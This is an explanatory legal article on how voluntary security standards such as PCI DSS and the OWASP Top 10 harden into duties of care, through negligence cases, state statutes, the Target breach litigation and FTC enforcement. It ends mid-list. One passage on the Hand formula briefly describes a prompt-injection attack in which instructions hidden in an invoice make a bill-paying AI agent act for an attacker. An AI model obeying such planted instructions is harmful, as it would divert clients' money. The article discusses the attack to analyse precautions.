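# How voluntary security frameworks for AI agents may become legal duties of care

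## What a duty of care is and how a voluntary framework can shape it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain other people. It is part of the law of negligence, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness harms them. Negligence is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. In the United States it is mostly common law, which judges made case by case, and it differs from state to state. The obligation is so general that the same standard of "reasonable care" applies to a barge owner and a software company, and a court decides after the event what reasonable care would have meant at the time.

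Voluntary frameworks can fill that gap. These are published sets of security or risk practices that no law requires anyone to follow when they first appear. The publisher may be a government agency, a trade association or a group of volunteers. Older frameworks deal with ordinary data security, and newer ones deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the best train from Paris to London and also books the ticket. An agent that can spend money can also lose it, and nobody can sue the agent for the loss. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the law treats AI as property with no rights or duties of its own. Any duty of care therefore has to fall on the people and companies that build, configure or use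 the agent. What that duty requires is unsettled, though scholars have begun to propose standards.

### The four elements of negligence

A plaintiff has to establish four elements: that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the level of care the law demanded in the circumstances), that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. The judge decides whether a duty exists, which is a question of law, and may do so before either side has produced any evidence. The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

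The complaint in *Dittman v. UPMC*, a 2018 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, alleged each element of negligence. Hackers had broken into the computers of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) and taken the names, social security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees. Criminals then used some of the data to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC owed them a duty because it had required the information as a condition of employment, that it breached this duty through weak security and monitoring, and that the breach caused their losses. To support the allegation of breach, they said UPMC had fallen short of industry standards by failing to encrypt data properly, set up adequate firewalls or use an adequate authentication protocol.

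A voluntary framework usually bears on whether an organisation breached its duty of care, because its list of security measures describes what a careful organisation does. The list does not specify to whom the organisation owes that care. The framework can also matter to causation, but an omitted measure helps the plaintiff only if it would have prevented the loss.

Duty and breach are not fully separate questions, however. When the trial court dismissed the UPMC employees' claim in 2015, it refused to recognise a duty partly because there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data. It thought expert testimony and jury verdicts were not a workable way to develop them. A respected framework would weaken that objection, so it may make a duty easier to recognise, even though it cannot create one.

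### Courts disagree about whether the duty exists

The trial court also foresaw "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits", and noted that the Pennsylvania legislature had considered data breaches and chosen to require only that organisations notify the victims. A divided intermediate court agreed and added that employers should not have to pay for more security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether.

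The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected both decisions. It started from an old rule that anyone who does an affirmative act must take reasonable care to protect others against unreasonable risks arising from it. UPMC's affirmative act was to collect its employees' data and store it on an internet-connected system, allegedly without adequate protection, which created the risk of theft. The court was therefore applying an existing duty to new facts, and did not need the five-factor policy test that Pennsylvania uses for creating new duties. UPMC argued that criminals had done the harm, but a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant who should have realised that its own conduct created the opportunity for that crime. The notification statute had no bearing on the care due before a breach, because it concerned what happens afterwards.

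The court heard the appeal at a preliminary stage, when it had to take the employees' allegations as true. It held that UPMC owed a duty but did not decide whether UPMC had breached it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) described the ruling as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) thought that other courts might follow the ruling or that it might turn out to be an outlier, since intermediate courts in other states had ruled the other way.

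Georgia's highest court reached the opposite result six months later. According to Justia's summary of *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell*, the department had made a spreadsheet with the names, social security numbers and other details of 4,757 people who had applied for unemployment benefits or other services. An employee accidentally emailed it to about 1,000 recipients. Thomas McConnell, who was on the list, sued for the cost of credit monitoring and similar expenses. He relied on an earlier Georgia case that described a general duty "to all the world" not to expose others to unreasonable risk. According to Midpage (2019), the court disapproved that language and held that the complaint stated no negligence claim.

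McConnell's statutory arguments also failed. One statute contained only legislative findings and, according to the court's opinion as quoted by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, did not "prohibit or require any conduct at all". Another prohibited the public display of social security numbers, but the court read it as covering intentional disclosure, not accidental disclosure.

The two decisions start from different legal principles. The Georgia court refused to start from a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, while the Pennsylvania decision starts from something very close to that. The facts also differ, since UPMC was an employer whose systems were hacked, leading to tax fraud, whereas the Georgia case concerned a state agency's mistake and McConnell alleged no identity theft. But the Georgia court did not rest its decision on those differences. An analysis on JD Supra called the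 Georgia ruling a powerful tool for data breach defendants wherever Georgia law governs. If a company ignored a voluntary framework and leaked personal data, a lawsuit over the leak could therefore reach a jury in Pennsylvania but be dismissed at the outset in Georgia.

### The economic loss rule

UPMC also relied on the economic loss rule, which in its broad form bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without physical injury or property damage. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise have no natural end. The Pennsylvania opinion discusses an older case in which a derailed train forced a factory to cut production and its workers sued the railway for lost wages. That court rejected the claim, reasoning that if the workers could recover, so could everyone else in the economic chain.

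The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied a narrower version, which it had borrowed from South Carolina in 2005. Under this version, whether a plaintiff can recover in tort depends on the source of the duty, not the type of loss. A plaintiff who alleges only a breach of a contractual duty must sue in contract. If the duty exists independently of any contract, the plaintiff may recover financial loss in tort, as clients have long done from careless accountants and lawyers. UPMC's duty arose under the common law, so the claim survived. Business groups supporting UPMC told the court that most jurisdictions apply the broad form, so a plaintiff elsewhere should not count on Pennsylvania's reading.

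The rule will probably matter a good deal for AI agents, because many of the errors a software agent can make, such as sending a mistaken payment, cost money but injure nobody. If the person who loses the money is the developer's own customer, the two will usually have a contract, and even a Pennsylvania court might then leave the dispute to contract law.

### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

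Even if a duty exists and the loss is recoverable, the court must still decide what reasonable care required. Courts have long used custom, meaning what others in the same trade usually do, as one source of evidence.

The leading American case on custom concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off the New Jersey coast, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and that evening's forecast warned of fresh to strong winds. Neither crew heard it because the only radio receivers aboard were the masters' personal sets, which did not work.

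In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers, even though only one line in the trade supplied them. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard of reasonableness, since a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave tugs warnings they could not get any other way. Causation was also clear enough. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that day after a milder forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same had he received the evening forecast.

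Following the framework everyone else follows is therefore persuasive evidence of care, but it does not make a company immune. Courts have since found other industries' standards inadequate, including those of blood banks early in the AIDS epidemic. The case also weakens the defense of a company that ignores a framework because hardly anyone has adopted it yet. Hand observed that there was no custom about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. Where some in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. The few early adopters of a new framework for AI agents are in roughly the same position as the one line of tugs that had receivers. The framework's publication helps to show that a precaution was known and available, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the precaution was cheap and effective.

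### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Fifteen years later Hand expressed the weighing of cost against risk in algebra. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after the crew of the tug *Carroll* adjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller punctured the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether this absence was a fault that should reduce what the barge's owner could recover.

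No general rule could settle it, wrote Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, because the answer depends on three variables: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

Having an attendant aboard during daylight working hours was a fair requirement in a crowded wartime harbour where barges were constantly shifting about, and the owner recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether an attendant also had to stay aboard at night, and said that if custom did not require this, custom should perhaps control.

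Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its clients' bills. An attacker could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an invoice, to make it act for the attacker. Requiring a person to approve each payment to a new account would cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss to the clients from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $500,000 a year (5% of $10 million) to $100,000. The control would save $400,000 a year in expected loss, twice what it costs, so leaving it out would point to a breach of the duty of care.

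The control's cost has to be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. Had the control lowered the chance of a loss only to 4%, it would have saved $100,000, half its cost, and omitting it would have been reasonable. Someone who mistakenly compared the $200,000 cost with the original $500,000 expected loss would still find the company negligent. With these figures, the control is worth having only if it cuts the chance by more than two percentage points. The same reasoning limits how much care the law can require. With the approval step in place, only $100,000 of expected loss remains, so a further control costing $150,000 would not be worth buying even if it worked perfectly. Reasonable care never required companies to stop every breach, which also answers the Pennsylvania judges who saw little point in a duty that could not do so.

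Courts do not decide negligence cases by calculation. Feldman and Kim argue, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern economists attribute to him. The current formulation, quoted in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, keeps the three variables as the primary factors for judging reasonable care but drops the equation. For a new technology, nobody knows the probability of harm, and a framework does not supply it. A framework does offer some evidence that people who know the field took a risk seriously and thought a precaution practicable, though only for the risks it covers. That may be the best evidence a jury can get.

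### Breaking a statute and departing from a private standard

A legislature can do some of this weighing in advance. The modern rules are in the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body. A person is negligent if they violate, without excuse, a statute designed to protect against the type of accident that happened, and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. Lawyers call this negligence per se. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* explains that it is a way of proving breach. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage.

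In *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, Kritchevsky (2018) illustrates the difference between law and private standards with the example of a child who drowns in a hotel pool.

| What the hotel did | Effect in a negligence case |
|---|---|
| Broke a law requiring a fence, with no excuse | Negligent in itself; the jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death |
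| Obeyed every law on pools | Evidence of care, but the jury may find that more was necessary |
| Departed from a private body's pool safety standard | Evidence of carelessness, which the jury weighs with everything else |
| Followed the private standard | Evidence of care, but not conclusive |

Obeying the law is not enough to prove reasonable care because statutes usually set minimums for ordinary conditions. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in a storm can still be negligent. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, on NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards or government rules is evidence of ordinary care but "is not conclusive".

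Negligence per se applies only if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. In the tug case, a federal law already required radio transmitters on ships for calling for help, but it had nothing to do with receiving forecasts. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* also excuses some violations, for instance where the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply or where compliance would have been more dangerous than the violation. The Restatement's provisions on negligence per se come from a volume on physical and emotional harm, so they do not settle what happens when the only loss is financial. About a dozen states treat a violation only as some evidence of negligence.

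Kritchevsky finds the usual reasons for binding a jury to a legislature's standards, but not to an expert body's, weak. The Restatement relies mainly on deference to the legislature as the authoritative voice of the community, since it would be awkward for a court to call conduct reasonable after the legislature has prohibited it. But if the aim is to replace a jury's guess with informed judgment, specialists have at least as good a claim as generalist lawmakers, and statutes go out of date just as private standards do. The doctrine of negligence per se also did not begin with statutes. In 1841 a Pennsylvania court applied the term to a ship anchored at night without the customary lights, though no law required them. Kritchevsky would return to treating law and custom alike, by making a violation of either only evidence of negligence.

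Most courts have not taken that course, so a framework's legal status matters more than the quality of its contents. Private standards and government agency recommendations both count as custom, so they are evidence for the jury. If a legislature ratifies a private standard, courts treat a violation as negligence per se, even if the standard's wording has not changed. The Restatements have gained legal force in a similar way. They are not binding when the Institute publishes them, but Pennsylvania's highest court formally adopted one section, on information that professionals supply carelessly, as state law.

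### Six ways a framework can gain legal force

A voluntary framework hardens when courts, contracts or regulators come to treat it as required. There are six main routes:

- Enough of a trade adopts the framework that a court admits it as evidence of custom, which the jury remains free to reject.
- A customer or business partner writes the framework into a contract, so that ignoring it is a breach of contract.
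- A regulator adopts the framework, either in a formal rule or as its own yardstick for deciding whether a firm's security was reasonable.
- A legislature names the framework in a statute, as a minimum or as a safe harbour, which is a rule giving a defendant who followed it a defence, a presumption or lower damages.
- An insurer makes the framework's measures a condition of cover, so that a firm without them pays more or goes uninsured.
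- The firm itself tells the public that it follows the framework, and becomes open to a claim of deception if it does not.

Contract terms, insurance conditions and public promises do not depend on a duty of care in tort, so a ruling like Georgia's does not affect them.

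## The payment card standard: from private contract to state law

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) became binding through contracts several years before any legislature adopted it. Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands first ran separate security programmes for merchants, with overlapping rules. In December 2004 they merged these into one standard, and in 2006 they founded a private body, the PCI Security Standards Council, to maintain it. No law required anyone to follow the standard, but the brands controlled the payment networks and made compliance a condition of using them.

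### What the standard requires and who enforces it

The standard covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. It has twelve requirements under six headings. Charles Zimmerman and the other lawyers for the banks that sued the retailer Target set out the version in force in 2013 in their *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014):

| Heading | Requirements |
|---|---|
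| Secure network | Maintain a firewall; change the passwords and settings that vendors supply |
| Cardholder data | Protect stored data; encrypt data sent over public networks |
| Vulnerabilities | Keep antivirus software up to date; develop and maintain secure systems |
| Access control | Limit access to staff who need it; give each user a unique ID; restrict physical access |
| Monitoring and testing | Log all access to networks and card data; test security regularly |
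| Policy | Maintain a security policy for all personnel |

The detailed text breaks each requirement into items that an assessor can mark as in place or not, which makes the standard a checklist. Earlier versions cited guidance on secure software from OWASP, a volunteer web security group.

A merchant sends each card payment to its own bank, the acquiring bank, which passes it over the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The Council owns the standard, but Visa enforces it on its own network, according to Visa's *PCI DSS compliance information*. An acquiring bank must make sure that its merchants comply, and if one does not, Visa can charge the bank a sum called an assessment. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* adds that the bank must pay and must not tell anyone that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant. The bank then recovers the money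 under its own contract with the merchant.

Target's breach in late 2013 led to one such charge. Mastercard billed Target's acquiring banks $26.6 million, and Target had agreed to indemnify them. Douglas Meal, one of Target's lawyers, described the calculation to the court in *Declaration of Douglas H. Meal, Esq* (2015). For the cost of replacing and monitoring cards, Mastercard multiplied the number of exposed cards by a fixed rate, then took off 40%, mainly for cards that would have expired or had already appeared in earlier alerts. For fraud, it took the counterfeit fraud that banks reported on the exposed cards, subtracted the amount it would have expected without the breach, and made some smaller adjustments. This came to $11.0 million for replacement and monitoring and $15.6 million for fraud, together about $3 for each of the 8.8 million Mastercard accounts involved.

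Mastercard's rules allow such a charge only if Mastercard finds that a violation of its security rules led to the theft. Mastercard made that finding, and the acquiring banks appealed to Mastercard's own appeals committee. The money goes to the issuing banks, which have to replace the cards and reimburse cardholders for fraud, but the scheme provides only partial compensation. The issuing banks have no contract with the merchant, so to recover the rest they need a statute or a tort claim.

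### Minnesota, Nevada and Washington

In 2007 the Minnesota Legislature passed the Plastic Card Security Act, codified as *Access Devices; Breach of Security*. The act copies one PCI DSS rule without naming the standard. A business that accepts cards may not "retain the card security code data", the PIN verification number or the full contents of the magnetic stripe after the bank has authorised the payment (or, for a debit payment with a PIN, more than 48 hours after authorisation). If a business that has broken this rule suffers a breach, it "shall reimburse the financial institution" that issued the cards for its reasonable costs, including new cards, refunds and notices to customers. The bank does not have to prove carelessness or, on the face of the text, that the retained data contributed to the breach.

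InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) contrasts this with Nevada, which adopted the entire standard two years later. Under the Nevada statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a business that accepts cards "shall comply with the current version" of PCI DSS. A business that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Ohio later made PCI compliance part of a statutory defence as well.

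Nevada law requires compliance with the "current" version of the standard, so a private council decides what the law requires. In *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009), InfoLawGroup called the standard's constant revision one of the biggest problems with the requirement. The standard was at version 1.2 when the law passed. The Council published version 4.0 in 2022 and version 4.0.1 in June 2024, and most of the new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Nevada merchants therefore had new legal duties that the state's legislature had not voted on. The drafters also seem to have misunderstood who sets the timetable. The statute requires compliance by the date in the standard or a date the Council sets, but Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) pointed out that the card companies set the deadlines.

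Washington used the standard only as a defence. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1149* (2010) applies to businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year, and to payment processors. A business or processor that "fails to take reasonable care" to guard card data, and so causes a breach, must repay issuing banks the reasonable cost of replacing Washington residents' cards. A court may subtract any amount the bank has already recovered through the card network.

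The business is not liable under this law if it had encrypted the data or "was certified compliant" with PCI DSS. An annual assessment proves compliance if it was done within the year before the breach, and for this purpose it "is nonrevocable". The legislature seems to have foreseen attempts to withdraw a certificate after a breach. The codified text, the Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors*, still had the same wording as of September 2023.

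The three laws give the same private standard different legal effects. A Minnesota merchant that keeps forbidden data must pay after a breach, however careful it was otherwise. Nevada makes the whole standard a legal duty and protects businesses that meet it from liability. Washington requires only reasonable care, and a business can defeat a claim by showing that it was certified as compliant with the standard.

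### The banks' case against Target

The Target litigation tested the standard in an ordinary negligence claim. According to the banks, attackers emailed malware to one of Target's refrigeration contractors, stole its login, and entered Target's network in mid-November 2013. They moved from the contractor's area to the payment systems and infected the tills with malware that copied card data as customers paid. Target's security software raised alerts from late November, but Target did not act on them until the federal government contacted it on 12 December.

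In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, the banks relied on PCI DSS to allege that Target owed them a duty to provide security "consistent with industry standards and requirements" and that its decision not to comply with those standards created a foreseeable risk. They alleged that Target breached its duty by omitting measures the industry's rules required, and named two: removing unneeded default accounts and monitoring the integrity of critical files. They also alleged that by agreeing to follow PCI DSS, Target had represented that its systems were secure.

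In a *Memorandum and Order* (2014), Judge Paul Magnuson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let three of the four claims proceed. On negligence, Target argued that it had no duty to protect the banks from criminals unless it and the banks had a special relationship. Magnuson agreed that they had none but held that the banks did not need one, because they alleged that Target's own conduct had created the risk. The allegation that Target had switched off a security feature was enough by itself. Pennsylvania's highest court used much the same reasoning in the UPMC case four years later.

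Minnesota courts also weigh policy before they recognise a duty, including the burden it would place on the defendant. Magnuson found support for a duty in the Plastic Card Security Act, which showed that the legislature wanted companies to protect card data. When Target warned of a heavy burden, Magnuson cited the card networks' operating rules and replied that the parties to card transactions had already voluntarily assumed similar duties toward one another.

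An analysis on JD Supra objected that those rules bind only the networks' members, which are banks. A merchant may promise its own bank to follow PCI DSS, but it promises the issuing banks nothing. This is correct, and it would be a serious objection if Magnuson had based the duty on the rules themselves. But he considered them only when assessing the burden on Target. Target had already agreed to do the work, so for that question it hardly matters to whom it made the promise.

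Magnuson never named PCI DSS. The standard affected his decision indirectly, through a statute that copied one of its rules and through the contracts that enforced it. He dismissed only the claim that depended most directly on the standard, that Target had misrepresented its security, because the banks had not alleged that they relied on anything Target said or left out. He gave them 30 days to amend.

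Target's challenge to the claim under the Plastic Card Security Act was more technical. Target said the thieves had copied the data from live transactions, so it made no difference what else Target had stored. The banks answered that the malware had kept the stolen data on Target's servers for up to six days, and that the thieves could not have obtained the cards' security codes without data Target had stored. Magnuson held that these allegations were enough for the claim to survive at the pleading stage. The negligence per se claim survived too, because Target's only argument against it was that the statutory claim failed.

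In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Financial Institution Plaintiffs' Motion* (2015), the banks reported that Verizon, the forensic investigator, had found Target out of compliance with PCI DSS in several material respects and had concluded that the breach would not have happened without Target's security failings. In September 2015 the court certified a class action and, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2015), applied Minnesota law to all the banks because Target had its headquarters and servers in the state and made its security decisions there. Banks across the country could therefore rely on the duty that Minnesota recognised.

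The lawsuit may also have changed what the banks would accept under the card networks' own scheme. In April 2015 Mastercard and Target offered issuing banks up to $19 million to settle, on condition that banks with at least 90% of the accounts gave up their claims. Meal compared this with earlier offers after breaches at the retailer TJX and the payment processor Heartland, which averaged $0.92 and $1.05 per account. Banks with more than 99% of the accounts accepted each of those offers. The Target offer failed even though it was worth up to about $2.15 per account, probably because the banks now had a negligence claim that had survived a motion to dismiss. Target's separate settlement with Visa issuers could cost it up to $67 million, according to Chain Store Age's *Target faces class action suit* (2015).

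By December 2015 the class had also settled, and the banks were asking the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2015) for preliminary approval. No jury ever decided whether failing to follow PCI DSS makes a merchant careless, or whether following it is enough to show reasonable care.

### Firms that passed an assessment and then lost card data

Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan (2014), told the Senate in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* that the security firm Trustwave had certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013. The attackers got in about eight weeks later, and Verizon counted 39,292,617 cards at risk.

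The Star Tribune reported a similar history at Heartland, which attackers breached in 2008, about two months after Trustwave had found it compliant. Federal prosecutors later put the theft at about 130 million card numbers. The newspaper counted at least six companies besides Target, including Heartland, that were breached after Trustwave had cleared them. Nobody outside the card networks could work out the full number, because Visa and Mastercard kept their lists of merchants and assessors secret.

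The card industry answered that these firms had not really been compliant. In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies, as Computerworld reported. About a week later Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, told a conference that PCI DSS was the best defence available against data theft and that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach (CU Times, 2009). Bob Russo, who ran the PCI Council, made the same claim. In *A Very Revealing Statement by the PCI Council*, an analyst at Securosis replied that if so many certified firms turn out not to comply, the certification process has broken down.

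The industry's claim is false if compliance means holding a certificate, but Richey and Russo meant actual compliance on the day of the breach, which is harder to test. A certificate describes the systems an assessor examined on certain dates, while Visa expects a merchant to comply at all times. Only a forensic investigation can establish what was in place at the time of the attack. The claim can be disproved in principle, and Visa's rules allow for this, since Visa may waive its charge if investigators find no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. In practice, the card networks control the test. Target told its shareholders in March 2014 that it expected the networks' investigator to find it non-compliant whatever its assessor had said, because investigators regularly did so in such cases.

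Even an honest investigator would probably find a violation after a breach, because the standard has hundreds of detailed items and someone who knows that attackers got in has good reason to keep looking. How much the industry's record proves depends on how often the same search would find a violation at a firm that had not been breached. Verizon, which also assesses companies, found in its routine assessments that 27.9% of organisations were fully compliant in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020.

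The claim that no compliant firm has suffered a breach is very weak evidence that the standard works unless someone also examines unbreached firms just as thoroughly, to learn how common violations are among them. Suppose compliance does nothing to prevent breaches. If a search would find violations at 72% of all firms, in line with the 2019 figure, the chance that ten breached firms in a row all fail is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, so an unbroken record would be good evidence that compliance helps. But if a forensic search would find a violation at 99% of firms, ten failures in a row would happen about 90% of the time.

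A certified firm can be non-compliant either because its security lapsed after the assessment or because the assessor missed something. The banks' evidence suggests that both happened at Target. In October 2013, after the assessment, Target disabled some features of its antivirus software. But according to the *Memorandum of Law*, investigators also found unencrypted card data on Target's servers that was almost ten years old. Staff had found such data in 292 stores in April 2012, and Target had postponed signing that year's compliance statement as a result. Old card data must therefore have been somewhere in Target's systems when Trustwave certified the company, though perhaps outside the part Trustwave examined. The banks also alleged that Target had never required its contractor to use two-factor authentication.

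According to Visa's *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (2015), most of the large US merchants that suffered breaches had completed PCI validation beforehand, but their systems did not match what the assessor had reviewed.

The difference between being certified and being compliant matters a good deal once legal consequences under a statute depend on compliance. At a February 2014 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2015), Representative Gregg Harper said the committee had heard that any breached company was unlikely to turn out to be fully compliant. He asked whether making PCI DSS a federal standard would set businesses up to fail. Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that the agency asks whether security was reasonable and treats industry standards as one factor.

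Nevada's shield has the weakness Harper described, because it protects a business only if it "is in compliance". If an investigation after a breach nearly always finds some violation, the shield will rarely protect anyone. Washington avoids this by relying on the certificate and forbidding anyone to revoke it, but then a business keeps its defence even if the assessor was wrong. Target's certificate was about eight weeks old when the attackers got in, so Target would have had a complete defence to a claim under Washington's law.

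## The OWASP Top 10 for web applications and the FTC's data security cases

The OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious flaws in web applications, began as teaching material for programmers, unlike PCI DSS, which the card brands wrote as a set of rules they could enforce through contracts. Within about two years of the list's first edition in 2003, the card industry had written it into PCI DSS, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was referring businesses to it. The FTC has since brought dozens of cases over security flaws, many of them on OWASP's list, without issuing a data security rule for businesses in general.

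### How OWASP compiles the list

OWASP, which began as the Open Web Application Security Project, is an open community that publishes free guidance on secure software. It has issued eight editions of the Top 10 and now has a separate list for AI agents. In its notes on the 2004 edition, OWASP called identifying the "top" vulnerabilities "a virtually impossible task" because experts did not agree on what web application security covered.

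The 2007 edition drew its ten categories from the vulnerabilities that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had recorded in 2006 (OWASP, 2007). The editors overrode the data where they thought it misleading. Cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended, ranked 36th in MITRE's data, but the editors put it fifth because they believed it was more common than the data suggested.

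The current edition of the Top 10 came out in November 2025, four years after the previous one (Hipolito, 2025, *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern*). Security companies and other contributors supplied test results from more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, the editors measured the share of applications with at least one instance, so an application with 4,000 instances counted the same as one with four. They chose eight of the ten categories from this data and two from a survey of practitioners.

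OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that it includes the survey because test data lags behind new kinds of flaws. Researchers need time to discover a new kind of flaw, and toolmakers need more time to automate a test for it, so years may pass before anyone can measure it at scale. Failures in the software supply chain, such as a compromised component from an outside supplier, hardly appear in the data, but they now rank third because survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for them. The ten categories cover 248 of the 968 weaknesses in MITRE's dictionary, though many of the others have little to do with web applications.

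OWASP has described the list's purpose inconsistently. Its *Top 10 2004* called the list an "awareness document" but urged all companies to adopt it and start making sure that their applications contained none of the ten flaws. Three years later, OWASP described the list as "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard". It asked readers not to adopt the list as a policy or standard without talking to OWASP first, and noted that at least 300 issues affect the security of a web application.

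### SQL injection

Injection ranked second in 2007 and ranks fifth now. Its best-known form involves SQL, the language most websites use to query their databases. When a customer types a name into a search box, a badly written site pastes the text into the command it sends to the database. An attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and make it return other customers' records. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database always handles the text as data. This fix takes little work, and programmers have known about it for decades.

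### From awareness document to requirement

MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2004)* describes the 2004 edition "as required for compliance with PCI DSS version 1.1". Some people around OWASP had concerns about this. In the mailing-list discussion *OWASP Top Ten* (2005), OWASP's founder, Mark Curphey, wrote in July that the list needed "a serious re-think". The discussion also contains a warning that novice companies would use the list as a yardstick for testing, and that its adoption by the card industry was "a dangerous issue". One participant thought the card rules might only imply that merchants had to use the list, but added that "without any credible alternatives, implication is really a requirement".

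The list spread through purchasing too. According to OWASP, the agency that runs the US military's information systems named the list among the key practices for certifying those systems. Corporate buyers now commonly ask in security questionnaires whether a supplier tests its software against the Top 10, and the supplier's answer can end up in the contract.

The FTC began referring businesses to the list in June 2003, when it announced a settlement with the clothing company Guess and publicised a fact sheet that directed businesses to two "consensus lists of vulnerabilities and defenses", one of them OWASP's. OWASP later told its readers that the FTC "strongly recommends" the list to all companies. The fact sheet's wording was milder, presenting such lists as a way to take basic steps to reduce risk.

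*Standards for security* (Jones, 2004) reproduces a January 2004 message in which Jeff Williams, who led the Top 10 project, was "thrilled" that the FTC was pursuing companies for SQL injection flaws. Williams said the FTC was citing the Top 10 "as evidence that there is a trade practice". This is the argument from custom, although a list of flaws that experts warn against does not prove that most companies heed the warning. Williams also thought the list was easy enough for lawyers to apply in court. Jones worried about a climate of blaming whichever companies a random hacker happened to catch out.

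### Broken promises about security

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can bring a case on either ground alone (Solove, 2015), and its early security cases relied on deception. No law required a shop to promise anything about its security, but any promise it made had to be true.

Guess told customers of its online store that it stored all their information "in an unreadable, encrypted format at all times". According to the FTC, the site had been open to SQL injection since at least October 2000, and in February 2002 a visitor used the technique to read credit card numbers in plain text, which made the encryption claim false. Guess had also said that it had security measures in place. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003) treats this vague reassurance as a claim to have taken "reasonable and appropriate measures",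 which in effect made it a promise to take reasonable care. The claim was false because Guess had not taken appropriate steps to detect foreseeable vulnerabilities and prevent their exploitation.

Guess settled through a consent order, in which a company accepts binding terms without admitting that it broke the law. Guess had to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect customers' information for 20 years. It had to put named employees in charge, assess its risks, design and test safeguards against them, and adjust the programme as circumstances changed. An outside professional had to certify the programme within a year and every two years after that. Each violation of the order could cost up to $11,000. None of these terms specified a technical measure, even against SQL injection.

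The FTC used the same approach repeatedly. The pet supplies retailer Petco told customers that "no one except you can access" their information, but the FTC alleged that its site was also open to SQL injection. The agency faulted the electronics retailer Geeks.com for omitting simple, readily available defences against the attack, according to eWeek's *Geeks.com Settles FTC Charges*. After a similar theft, the clothing company Life is Good accepted outside audits every other year for 20 years. eWeek's *FTC Wags Finger at Retail Site for Weak Data Security* complained that the settlement was no punishment, since it merely listed things every site should already do.

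### The three-part test for unfairness

A company that made no security promises could not be liable for breaking them, so from 2005 the FTC also brought security cases under its unfairness power. Congress had deliberately left "unfair" undefined. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the leading appeals court decision on this power, recounts that a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices in 1914. The committee decided against it because, even if it wrote 20 of them into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others".

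The present test came out of a political defeat. In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising aimed at children as immoral and unethical. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the FTC told Congress that it would concentrate on injury to consumers, and in 1994 Congress put the new test into the statute. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

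1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
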